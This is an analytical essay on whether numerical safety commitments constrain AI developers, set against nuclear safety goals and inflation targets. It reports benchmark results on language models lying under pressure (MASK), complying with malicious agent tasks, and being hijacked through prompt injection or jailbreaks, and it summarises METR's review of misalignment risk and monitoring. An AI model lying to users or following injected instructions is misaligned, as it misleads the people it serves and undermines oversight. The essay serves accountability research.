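Nuclear power resembles AI development more than monetary policy does in one important respect, because its worst accidents are also too rare to count. In August 1986, seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a policy statement with numerical safety goals for plants. For people living near a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed a thousandth of their risk of death from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed a thousandth of their risk of it from all other causes. Since accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, the first goal amounts to about 1 in 2 million a year.

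Nobody can check this by counting deaths. Even core damage, a less extreme event, should occur less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation under the commission's later working guideline. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet of 100 reactors would have to run for three centuries, or 30,000 reactor-years, without core damage to show from experience alone that it meets that guideline.

Engineers calculate the risk instead. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would have to fail for it to continue, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years, each of its two emergency generators fails to start 3 times in 100, and the operators then fail to restore power in time once in 10. If the generators fail independently, the path has a probability of 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 per year, or about 1 in 220,000.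 The engineers repeat this for the other paths and add the results. This lets them estimate the risk of an accident too rare to count from more common failures, such as those found in regular generator tests.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. *R-BED* points out that without evidence of independence, the probability that two safeguards both fail could be as high as the smaller of their individual failure probabilities. In the example, a flood that disables both generators could raise the chance of losing them from 9 in 10,000 to as much as 3 in 100. The path would then have a probability of up to 1 in 6,700, which by itself exceeds the core-damage guideline. Something like this happened at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami flooded most of the plant's emergency generators.

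The worldwide record is also worse than the guideline. By the end of 2011, five reactors at commercial power stations had suffered major meltdowns in roughly 14,500 reactor-years, or about one per 3,000. The comparison is crude because the reactors differed greatly in design and three of the meltdowns shared a cause, but it is a reason not to treat a calculated probability as a measured one.

A developer could attempt a similar calculation, for example by estimating how often an attacker gets past the model's training, then a filter, then a monitor that reviews conversations. *R-BED* proposes measuring a safeguard's effect by running otherwise identical tests with it on and off, then comparing the most pessimistic estimate of harm with the safeguard to the most optimistic estimate without it. Outsiders could then examine a promised probability of harm piece by piece.

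It is harder to justify assuming that safeguards fail independently for AI than for a reactor's generators. One disguised request may get past the training, the filter and the monitor for the same reason, especially if all three rely on similar models. Attackers will look for such requests, whereas generators fail by accident. A developer may also replace its model within months and have to redo all its estimates, while a reactor runs for decades with much the same equipment.

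The nuclear goals show that a number can guide decisions even if nobody can ever observe whether it has been met. They are less useful for judging whether a promise binds the organisation that makes it, because the commission set them for an industry it licenses and inspects.

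## Have numerical commitments changed what AI developers do?

Unlike the owners of nuclear plants, AI developers mostly set their own safety numbers. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is the easiest to check because its safety framework contained two exact limits for ten months, and during that time it published test scores that anyone could compare with them.

### xAI's two limits

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that other leading developers publish as standard, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. On August 20 the company published a report on the model and a new safety framework. In the framework, xAI (2025) gave two conditions for deploying a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on the MASK test had to be below 1 in 2.

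MASK contains 1,000 questions like the one about living woolly mammoths at the San Diego Zoo, and compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers otherwise. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the developer's report on the model's tests and safeguards, defines the dishonesty rate as the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. A model with inconsistent beliefs can therefore score well. If it has no consistent belief on 200 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts its belief on 480 of the other 800, its rate is 48 percent, although it contradicted its belief on 60 percent of the questions where it had a consistent one.

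Grok 4 scored 43 percent, below xAI's limit of 50 percent. The score and the limit came out on the same day, so xAI probably knew when it chose the limit that its best model already complied. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that the models its researchers tested lied in 20 to 60 percent of cases, so many of them would have met the limit too.

### Two scores above the limit

Six days later, xAI published the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI ran the test before release, on the final version of the model, using the same method as for Grok 4.

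xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer every request that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. It added that the result was no serious concern, since it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. But elsewhere in the same card, xAI explained that it ran the usual safety tests because people could use the model as a general chatbot. AI Lab Watch pointed out that the company never directly acknowledged breaking its own limit. The framework did allow that the benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks shown by a benchmark, and a coding model might have qualified, but the card does not mention this exception.

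Grok 4 Fast, which can either reason before it answers or reply at once, followed in September. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives its dishonesty rate as 47 percent with reasoning and 63 percent without, so the model exceeded the limit when it didn't reason first.

xAI also tested a cheap remedy. When it added a short instruction to answer truthfully and not mislead the user, the rates fell to 21 percent with reasoning and 54 percent without. In one place xAI writes that it used such an instruction in Grok 4 Fast, and in another that the deployed version had none. The mode without reasoning was over the limit in either case. xAI recommended that developers who needed a truthful model turn reasoning on and add the instruction themselves.

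A company that had treated 50 percent as a condition of release would have withheld both models, restricted them, or at least explained why it was making an exception. The limit therefore did not constrain the company the first two times it should have.

### Scores just below the limit

In November 2025, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported scores of 49 percent with reasoning and 46 percent without. The first score is one point below the 50 percent limit, which could mean that the company worked to get under the limit, trained the model for this particular test, or was lucky.

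Chance is the easiest to estimate. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of the situations in which a model might lie, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. A model with a true rate of 51 percent would then pass about one time in four, and one with a true rate of 52 percent about one time in ten. So 49 percent is weak evidence that Grok 4.1's true rate was below 50, while 46 percent is fairly strong evidence. The scores of 63 and 71.9 percent are too far above 50 to be due to chance.

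xAI's limit applied to the score on MASK itself, though, and the questions in MASK are always the same. The score then varies only because a model may answer the same question differently on another day. If a model lies or tells the truth reliably on half of the questions and is equally likely to do either on the rest, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. A company could reduce it further by running the test several times and publishing the average, provided it decided beforehand how many times to run it.

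It is harder to tell honest effort from training for the test. xAI trained Grok 4.1 to be more honest, whereas for Grok 4 it had relied mainly on an instruction. The company reports that this training lowered the dishonesty rate but doesn't say by how much, or whether the training examples resembled MASK questions. If the model also improved greatly on pressure tests new to it, that would suggest it had become more honest, while improvement on MASK alone would suggest training for the test.

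There is one hint that the limit influenced where xAI put some of its effort. xAI also measures sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's wrong suggestion, but had no limit for it.

| Model and mode | Dishonesty rate (limit 50 percent) | Sycophancy rate (no limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47 percent | 10 percent |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49 percent | 19 percent |
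| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63 percent | 13 percent |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46 percent | 23 percent |

In the mode that had broken the limit, dishonesty fell by 17 points while sycophancy rose by 10. With reasoning turned on, dishonesty hardly changed and sycophancy nearly doubled. An advocate of published numbers would expect this, since such numbers give engineers more reason to work on whatever could embarrass the company. But xAI says it trained Grok 4.1 against sycophancy too. It also designed the model for more natural and fluid conversation, which may have made it more agreeable regardless of any limit. And an unusually bad score such as 63 percent tends to be followed by a better one anyway.

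### A new version of the test

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April 2026, reports a dishonesty rate of 27 percent. xAI obtained it on a "modified version" of MASK without describing the changes, yet its table sets the result beside Grok 4's 43 percent as if the two were comparable. Grok 4.20 can also work as a team of several agents, and xAI gave no score for that mode. Its reason was technical: MASK replaces the instructions a model normally receives, and this interferes with the instructions that each agent needs.

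xAI's December 2025 framework kept both limits, but the one it adopted on June 30, 2026 (xAI, 2026) contains neither and does not name MASK. The company now uses "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable.

Eight days after the new framework took effect, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5. xAI was by then part of SpaceX and also called itself SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67 percent. The test was now "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The company described the score as a release indicator that a model could neither pass nor fail. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a corrected rate of 1.90 percent. The company made the correction five days after the card's original date.

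| Model | Date of card | Test | Dishonesty rate | Below 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 20, 2025 | MASK | 43 percent | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 26, 2025 | MASK | 71.9 percent | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 19, 2025 | MASK | 47 percent | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 19, 2025 | MASK | 63 percent | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 17, 2025 | MASK | 49 percent | Yes |
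| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 17, 2025 | MASK | 46 percent | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 7, 2026 | Modified MASK | 27 percent | Yes, on a changed test |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | April 7, 2026 | None | Not reported | Unknown |
| Grok 4.5 | July 14, 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67 percent | No limit by then |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90 percent | No limit by then |

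The table leaves out Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7.

The new grading addresses a fair criticism, since a model told to act as a marketing assistant may be playing a role rather than deceiving when it promises visitors a mammoth. But the regrading also makes it impossible to tell how much more honest the models became. If a model contradicts its beliefs on 270 of 1,000 questions and is obviously playing a role on 263 of them, its rate falls from 27 percent to 0.7 percent without any change in its answers. A statistics office that changes its price index can avoid this problem by publishing the old and new series side by side for a while, but SpaceXAI published only the new series.

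### The limit on restricted questions

The other limit was stricter and closer to the harm that xAI wanted to prevent, but it is harder to check. The cards for Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast give no score for restricted questions. Grok 4.1's card gives a score for the filter that screens questions before they reach the model. The filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions and almost no restricted chemistry questions. When the testers disguised their questions with an attack called prompt injection, it missed 20 percent in biology and 12 percent in chemistry.

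xAI's limit concerned how often the model answered, and a model may refuse a question that the filter has let through. To stay below 5 percent under attack, Grok 4.1 would have had to refuse more than 75 percent of the biology questions that got past the filter and more than 58 percent of the chemistry ones. The framework did not specify whether disguised questions counted. If they didn't, Grok 4.1 met the limit comfortably, and if they did, outsiders can't tell whether it met it.

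For Grok 4.20, xAI wrote only that its filter refuses "almost all" direct requests about restricted chemistry and biology. It resumed publishing scores after its published limit was gone. Grok 4.5 failed to refuse 2.1 percent of dangerous biology questions and 3.3 percent of dangerous chemistry questions, and Grok 4.6 refused all of both. These questions come from a different internal collection, so the scores may not be comparable with earlier ones. Still, the company's models reliably refused dangerous questions when it had no published limit on them. The company later advertised Grok 4.7's ability to block malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

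This makes it hard to attribute the earlier refusals to the limit. Grok 4 already had filters for biological and chemical weapons when its model card and the first framework came out together. xAI said it added the filters because of the model's skill in those fields, a reason that would have applied without a limit.

An error in xAI's model cards shows how much outsiders depend on developers to check their own results. Besides restricted questions, xAI tests its models on several thousand requests for help with crimes, in six languages. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, xAI found that earlier cards had reported results only for the requests in English. Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast had both answered 0 percent of those. Across all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7 percent with reasoning and 5 percent without. The requests are private, so readers could hardly have found the error if xAI had not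 disclosed it.

### What the two limits left out

In both the August and the December framework, xAI planned to add limits based on other tests, but it had added none by the time it dropped the first two. Results on some of the tests without limits got much worse, though this broke none of xAI's promises. On AgentHarm, which asks models to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, Grok 4 complied 14 percent of the time and Grok 4.20 complied 30 percent. On AgentDojo, attackers trying to hijack a model succeeded 2 percent of the time against Grok 4 and 33 percent against Grok 4.20.

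Microsoft found similar weaknesses when it evaluated Grok 4.3 before offering it through its cloud service. Microsoft's *grok-4.3* warns customers that the model is less safe than others evaluated there. It was more likely to produce harmful content and easier to jailbreak.

xAI's record fits the sceptics' prediction of what happens when a numerical limit starts to constrain a company. xAI exceeded its limit on dishonesty, changed the test and then dropped the limit. The advocates can point out that xAI published the failing scores, whereas before August 2025 it had released its main model with no safety report. The limit also turned an obscure score of 71.9 percent into a definite breach. But public criticism of the Grok 4 release may have led to both the reports and the framework, in which case the limit didn't cause the reports.

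### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured "to date" for research over the next four years. A new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to do the research.

The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything near 20 percent.

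Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how one calculates the share. The pledge covered a share of the computing OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by mid-2023, to be used "over four years" at no set pace. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units at that point and used 20 of them for safety, at 5 per year. If its capacity tripled every year, those 5 units would be 1.7 percent of capacity after one year and 0.6 percent after two. Newspaper readers who thought a fifth of OpenAI's computing would go to safety would therefore have been wrong even if OpenAI had kept its promise exactly.

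The team also broke up before the deadline, so OpenAI could in principle have used the rest of the promised computing power through other groups. But it published no accounts that would show this, and the reporting suggests that the pledge did little to help the team compete with others in the company for computing power. The pledge was supposed to strengthen the people who cared about safety in this kind of argument. Leike's team could point only to an internal allocation that its own managers controlled, while a central bank's staff can point to a public inflation figure.

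The pledge may have changed little inside the company and had more influence on what outsiders expected. A researcher deciding where to work, or a legislator deciding whether to trust the industry, could have taken it as a sign of serious intent and acted accordingly.

### Anthropic's testing intervals

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. In an October 2024 review of the first year, the company disclosed that it had completed one set of tests three days late. It had also been unsure how to record changes to some provisional tests. In some cases it had left out standard techniques that might have raised a model's score slightly, such as letting the model reason step by step.

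Anthropic concluded that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk. Someone at the company noticed a three-day delay and thought it worth reporting, which suggests that the schedule had some force. The missing techniques matter more for safety, because leaving them out could make a dangerous model look harmless. A deadline doesn't prevent such omissions, and it can encourage them if staff cut corners to finish on time. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in the same revision, partly to avoid rushed testing.

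This is modest evidence that a numerical time limit can change what a developer does. A developer can comply with little effort or expense, and its employees can easily tell whether it has. But Anthropic would probably have tested its models before major releases anyway, so the interval may have affected when some tests happened more than how many there were. Outsiders also know of the lapses only because Anthropic reported them, so a company that kept quiet about a three-month delay would appear to have a better record than Anthropic.

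OpenAI gave another timing figure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), writing that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is more a description of what the system can do than a promise to use it. OpenAI can check the figure with a drill, but outsiders would have to be present to check it themselves. The figure also leaves out the time it takes somebody to notice a problem and give the order. If that takes an hour, the 35 seconds add only 1 percent. A commitment to a maximum time from the first sign of trouble to the halt, and to publishing the results of drills, would discipline OpenAI more.

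### Comparisons across companies

Individual cases may be unrepresentative, and two studies have scored many companies by a common method.

Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises responsibility for them. In the 2025 version of the study, total scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 percent, so even the top scorer could have raised its score by about half by borrowing from its competitors. The low scores are therefore only partly due to a lack of known solutions.

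This study measures the quality of documents. xAI could get credit for stating a precise limit on dishonesty, regardless of what it did when Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded that limit. A framework with a high score gives outsiders more to check, but the score isn't evidence that the developer behaves differently.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* comes closer to measuring what companies do. It uses a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

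A score of zero for security means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protection. The company may still protect its models but have good reasons to keep the details secret. The scores therefore reflect both how well companies kept their promises and how much they disclosed. The researchers recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

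Neither study can show what the commitments changed. The White House study did not score the same companies before 2023, so a company that scored 83 percent might already have been doing most of what the study measured. The commitments also contained hardly any numbers, so a high score would be little evidence of whether a numerical limit works better than a general promise.

### Safeguards before a release

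The best evidence that a commitment changed what a developer did comes from Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models. It had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, so it put the protections in place before the release. They included classifiers that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model.

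In this case a commitment began to bind and the developer that made it complied, as the advocates predict, even though the protections use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions from paying customers. The timing also fits their prediction, because the policy had required such protections long before Opus 4 existed. Karnofsky's account of departments that had to cooperate because of the policy explains how a written rule could have led the developer to adopt the protections.

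However, the threshold was stated in words, so this case supports commitments in general more than numerical ones. The vague wording may even have helped. Under a limit such as "no more than 50 percent on this test", a company whose model scored 49 could have released it without the protections. Anthropic's rule required the company to be confident that the model was safe enough, so uncertainty counted against release.

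Other developers took similar steps at about the same time. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, without definite proof that it was, and activated the protections its framework required. xAI had filters for weapons questions by August. Several frameworks may have worked as intended. Or all these companies may have reached the same level of capability and feared the same accident, lawsuit or regulation. In that case they would have added safeguards even without a policy, though perhaps later or less thoroughly.

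### Selection and the missing comparison group

Developers choose their own limits, usually knowing their current scores. If a company sets its limit 7 points above its current score, as xAI did, and scores vary from model to model with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 92 percent of its models will comply even if it makes no effort. A long record of compliance would therefore show mainly that the company had chosen its limit carefully. Breaches are more informative, because the company can't blame a regulator for setting an unreasonable limit.

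Some effects would also be invisible to the public, because a model held back for failing the test never gets a public model card. xAI may have retrained or abandoned models because they scored above 50 percent, and only its staff would know. The public record includes only the failures that a company released, so a limit could look ineffective even if it had stopped other releases.

Economists who study inflation targets face the same selection problem, but they can compare countries that have targets with countries that don't, because inflation figures exist for both. For AI developers, the equivalent would be to run the original MASK test on successive models from companies with and without a limit on dishonesty. If dishonesty rates fell equally in both groups, xAI's limit would have added nothing.

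Such a study would be small. Suppose six developers had a limit and six did not, and dishonesty rates had a standard deviation of 15 points across developers. The difference between the groups' average rates would have a standard error of 15 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or nearly 9 points, so an effect of less than about 17 points could easily be chance. Testing more models from each company would help less than it seems, since a company's models share data, methods and staff. Ball and Sheridan studied twenty countries and still could not rule out a useful effect.

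## Who checks the number and what a miss costs

When Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's limit on dishonesty, xAI itself published the score and released the model anyway. Outsiders could see the miss, but none of them was responsible for responding. Central banks have missed inflation targets under very different arrangements for monitoring and punishment, so their record gives some idea of whether monitoring or punishment matters more.

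### New Zealand's dismissal rule

New Zealand had the harshest formal penalty. The Reserve Bank's non-executive directors monitored the governor, and the finance minister could have the governor removed for inadequate performance against the Policy Targets Agreement. Walsh's interpretation of the Act as a near-optimal contract depends on this threat, but no government ever carried it out.

Several governments could have dismissed a governor for missing the target, but none did. Underlying inflation rose slightly above the 2 percent ceiling in 1995 and 1996, and Don Brash, the first governor under the Act, stayed until he left for politics in 2002. Inflation passed 5 percent in 2008 and spent all of 2015 below the 1 percent floor of a revised range. By 2022, when inflation exceeded 7 percent, a committee and a new law had replaced the original arrangement. The government reappointed the governor,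 Adrian Orr, that November.

The threat of dismissal may have worked even though it was never used. Kuttner and Posen suspected that it made the bank more rigid than anyone had intended. If so, it influenced policy before any miss occurred. But after each miss without a dismissal, the next governor had more reason to think the risk was small. Dismissal was also less likely because the directors assessed the governor's decisions more than the inflation that followed. This was fair to an unlucky governor, but it replaced a simple comparison of two numbers with an argument about what a reasonable central banker would have done.

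A central bank governor can lose the job without missing the target, as happened in Canada. King recalls that John Crow and the government failed to agree on the next target, which led to the decision in 1993 not to reappoint him. Inflation was by then below the path that Canada had published in 1991.

### Britain's open letters

Britain chose a milder penalty. Since 1997, the governor of the Bank of England has had to write a public letter to the chancellor whenever inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target. The letter explains why inflation missed the target, what the bank is doing about it and how long this should take.

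King, then governor, wrote the first letter in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1 percent. By early 2012 he had written more than a dozen, and inflation had peaked at 5.2 percent, but he served his full term. Andrew Bailey wrote letters regularly during the surge that took inflation to 11.1 percent in October 2022, and he also kept his job.

The letters put the bank's excuse on record, which helps with Canzoneri's problem of telling honest errors from deliberate inflation. If a governor blames energy prices and inflation stays high long after energy prices have fallen, critics can quote the letter. But the bank writes its own explanation, and a fourteenth letter is probably much less embarrassing than the first.

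King describes another standard, under which people judged policymakers by average inflation during their time in office. This makes it harder for policymakers to explain away each miss separately. A governor who served five years and let inflation run at 4 percent for one of them would need to average 1.5 percent over the other four to finish at 2 percent.

### Independence and transparency

In 1993, the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen rich countries by how independent their central banks were from politicians. Since the 1950s, inflation had averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and around 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent.

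The correlation between central bank independence and low inflation may overstate the effect of independence. Adam Posen argued that countries with a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation tend to have both low inflation and an independent central bank. King thinks independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for stable prices.

A central bank's legal independence is also a poor guide to its independence in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often the government replaced the governor was a better predictor of inflation. Argentina had almost one governor a year between 1950 and 1989.

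The evidence on transparency has a similar weakness. Nergiz Dincer and Barry Eichengreen scored more than a hundred central banks on how much they disclose, and found that inflation tended to vary less where central banks disclosed more. That could be because disclosure disciplines the bank, or because a bank with steady inflation has less to hide.

### Argentina's price index

All these arrangements depend on honest inflation figures. In early 2007 Argentina's government took control of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute, and removed the statistician in charge of it. For most of the next seven years INDEC reported inflation of roughly 10 percent, while private economists and some provincial statistics offices estimated 20 percent or more. Over eight years, prices double at 9 percent annual inflation and rise more than fivefold at 24 percent.

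The economist Alberto Cavallo exposed the gap with data the government didn't control. From October 2007 he used software to collect daily prices from supermarket websites in Argentina and four other Latin American countries. His online index closely followed the official one in Brazil, Chile and Colombia, but in Argentina it showed inflation nearly three times the official rate. Without the comparison with other countries, INDEC could have replied that online prices are unrepresentative.

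In 2011 Argentina's government fined private consultancies that published their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, whom the law protected from such fines, then published the average of those estimates every month. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina, its first censure of any member over statistics. The official figures became somewhat more realistic in 2014, but the statistics agency, INDEC, was rebuilt only after a new government took office in December 2015.

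Argentina had no formal inflation target in these years, but the government had other reasons to want a low figure. For example, payments on some government bonds rose with the official index, so understating inflation saved the government money. Cavallo's index gave people an accurate figure, but the bond contracts used INDEC's, so investors were still underpaid.

Verification therefore mattered more than the size of any penalty. The government already faced consequences for high inflation, and it avoided some of them by corrupting the measurement. A bigger penalty tied to the same index would have given it more reason to do so. Independent data limited the damage but did not end it, because nobody could make the government use them.

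### Turkey's 5 percent

Turkey's experience was nearly the opposite. Its central bank has aimed for 5 percent inflation since 2012, and inflation was above that at the end of every year from 2012 to 2025. It was 8.8 percent at the end of 2015, 20 percent in 2018 and 64 percent in 2022. Independent economists in Turkey have estimated much higher rates, but the official figures are enough to show that the bank missed its target.

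Turkish law requires the central bank to explain its misses to the government in an open letter, as in Britain. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who argues that high interest rates cause inflation, wanted lower rates and could dismiss the governor. He removed one governor in 2019 after a dispute over cutting rates. In March 2021 he removed another, Naci Ağbal, two days after the bank raised its rate from 17 to 19 percent. The next governor cut it to 14 percent by the end of the year, while inflation climbed to 36 percent.

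In the model of a broken promise, a miss in Turkey was certain to be detected, but the penalty was negative because a central bank governor risked more by pursuing the inflation target than by missing it. Better verification would therefore have achieved nothing. Voters could still punish the president, but they re-elected him in May 2023. He then appointed officials who raised the interest rate to 50 percent within a year.

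### What METR found at Anthropic

No statistics office measures the risk from an AI model, so an outside monitor has to rely heavily on what the developer shows it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

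METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and those changes did not alter any conclusion.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This makes their agreement with Anthropic less reassuring, since it may not hold for the next, more capable model. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

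That last doubt limits how much anyone can learn from a verdict of "low". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider initially sees a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's methods return "low" in 90 percent of cases where the risk is low and 70 percent of cases where it is high, the verdict lowers the outsider's estimate only to 16 percent. If the methods returned "low" in just 10 percent of high-risk cases, the estimate would fall to 3 percent.

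The review also shows the value of access to unpublished material. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's criticism can also change what a developer publishes. In May 2026, METR found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). METR then issued an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines.

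### More access and more redactions

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the private evidence and share their reasoned conclusions. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that six researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto and said it could demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture.

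The first results came on November 5 and concerned how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, and said it was protecting secrets that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

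In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as large but less than a doubling. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and wrote that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been accurate, but it hid how close the figure was to 2, and outsiders learned this only because someone else had read the private report.

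The AI commentator Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says that the rules for accountants would disqualify many such people from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But they don't answer the objection about revocable authority, because an evaluator that needs the company's permission to stay has less power than a bank examiner.

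Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Even an independent auditor would find it much harder to check whether a risk is "low" than whether inflation was below 3 percent.

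### How Anthropic's policy arranges external review

METR's reviews went further than Anthropic's policy generally requires. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires an external review only if a model crosses its threshold for automated research and the public report is significantly redacted, meaning that it leaves out information a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its chief executive, board, responsible scaling officer or Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted.

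The Trust, whose members hold no shares in Anthropic, helps choose the company's board. Since April 2026 it has been able to request a review in other cases too, according to Anthropic's version history of the policy. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers may not be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone who works there.

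Anthropic may redact the public report for legal reasons or to protect public safety, privacy or its intellectual property. Reviewers see nearly everything, and under its policy Anthropic asks them to say publicly whether the redactions were justified and whether they conceal anything material to a disagreement. But Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of receipt, and its chief executive and responsible scaling officer can approve a report before then, so the review may arrive too late to influence the decision.

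A developer may be less willing to admit crossing a threshold if the consequences are severe. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that its old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so would have required very expensive protections or even a pause. Under the new policy, crossing the threshold for automated research has milder consequences, so the company has less reason to deny it. The change may have made its reports more honest while making the threshold less of a constraint. Independent measurement would spare the company this trade-off, and it would have left Argentina's government with less to gain from controlling INDEC.

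### What the laws enforce

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework contains a numerical limit, the attorney general can enforce it by seeking a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover a misleading voluntary report. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law before it passed.

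Inexact wording leaves a developer room to dispute an alleged breach, as an early case showed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without protections that the company's own framework required for models highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the protections applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

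California has since opened a formal investigation of OpenAI over an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far.

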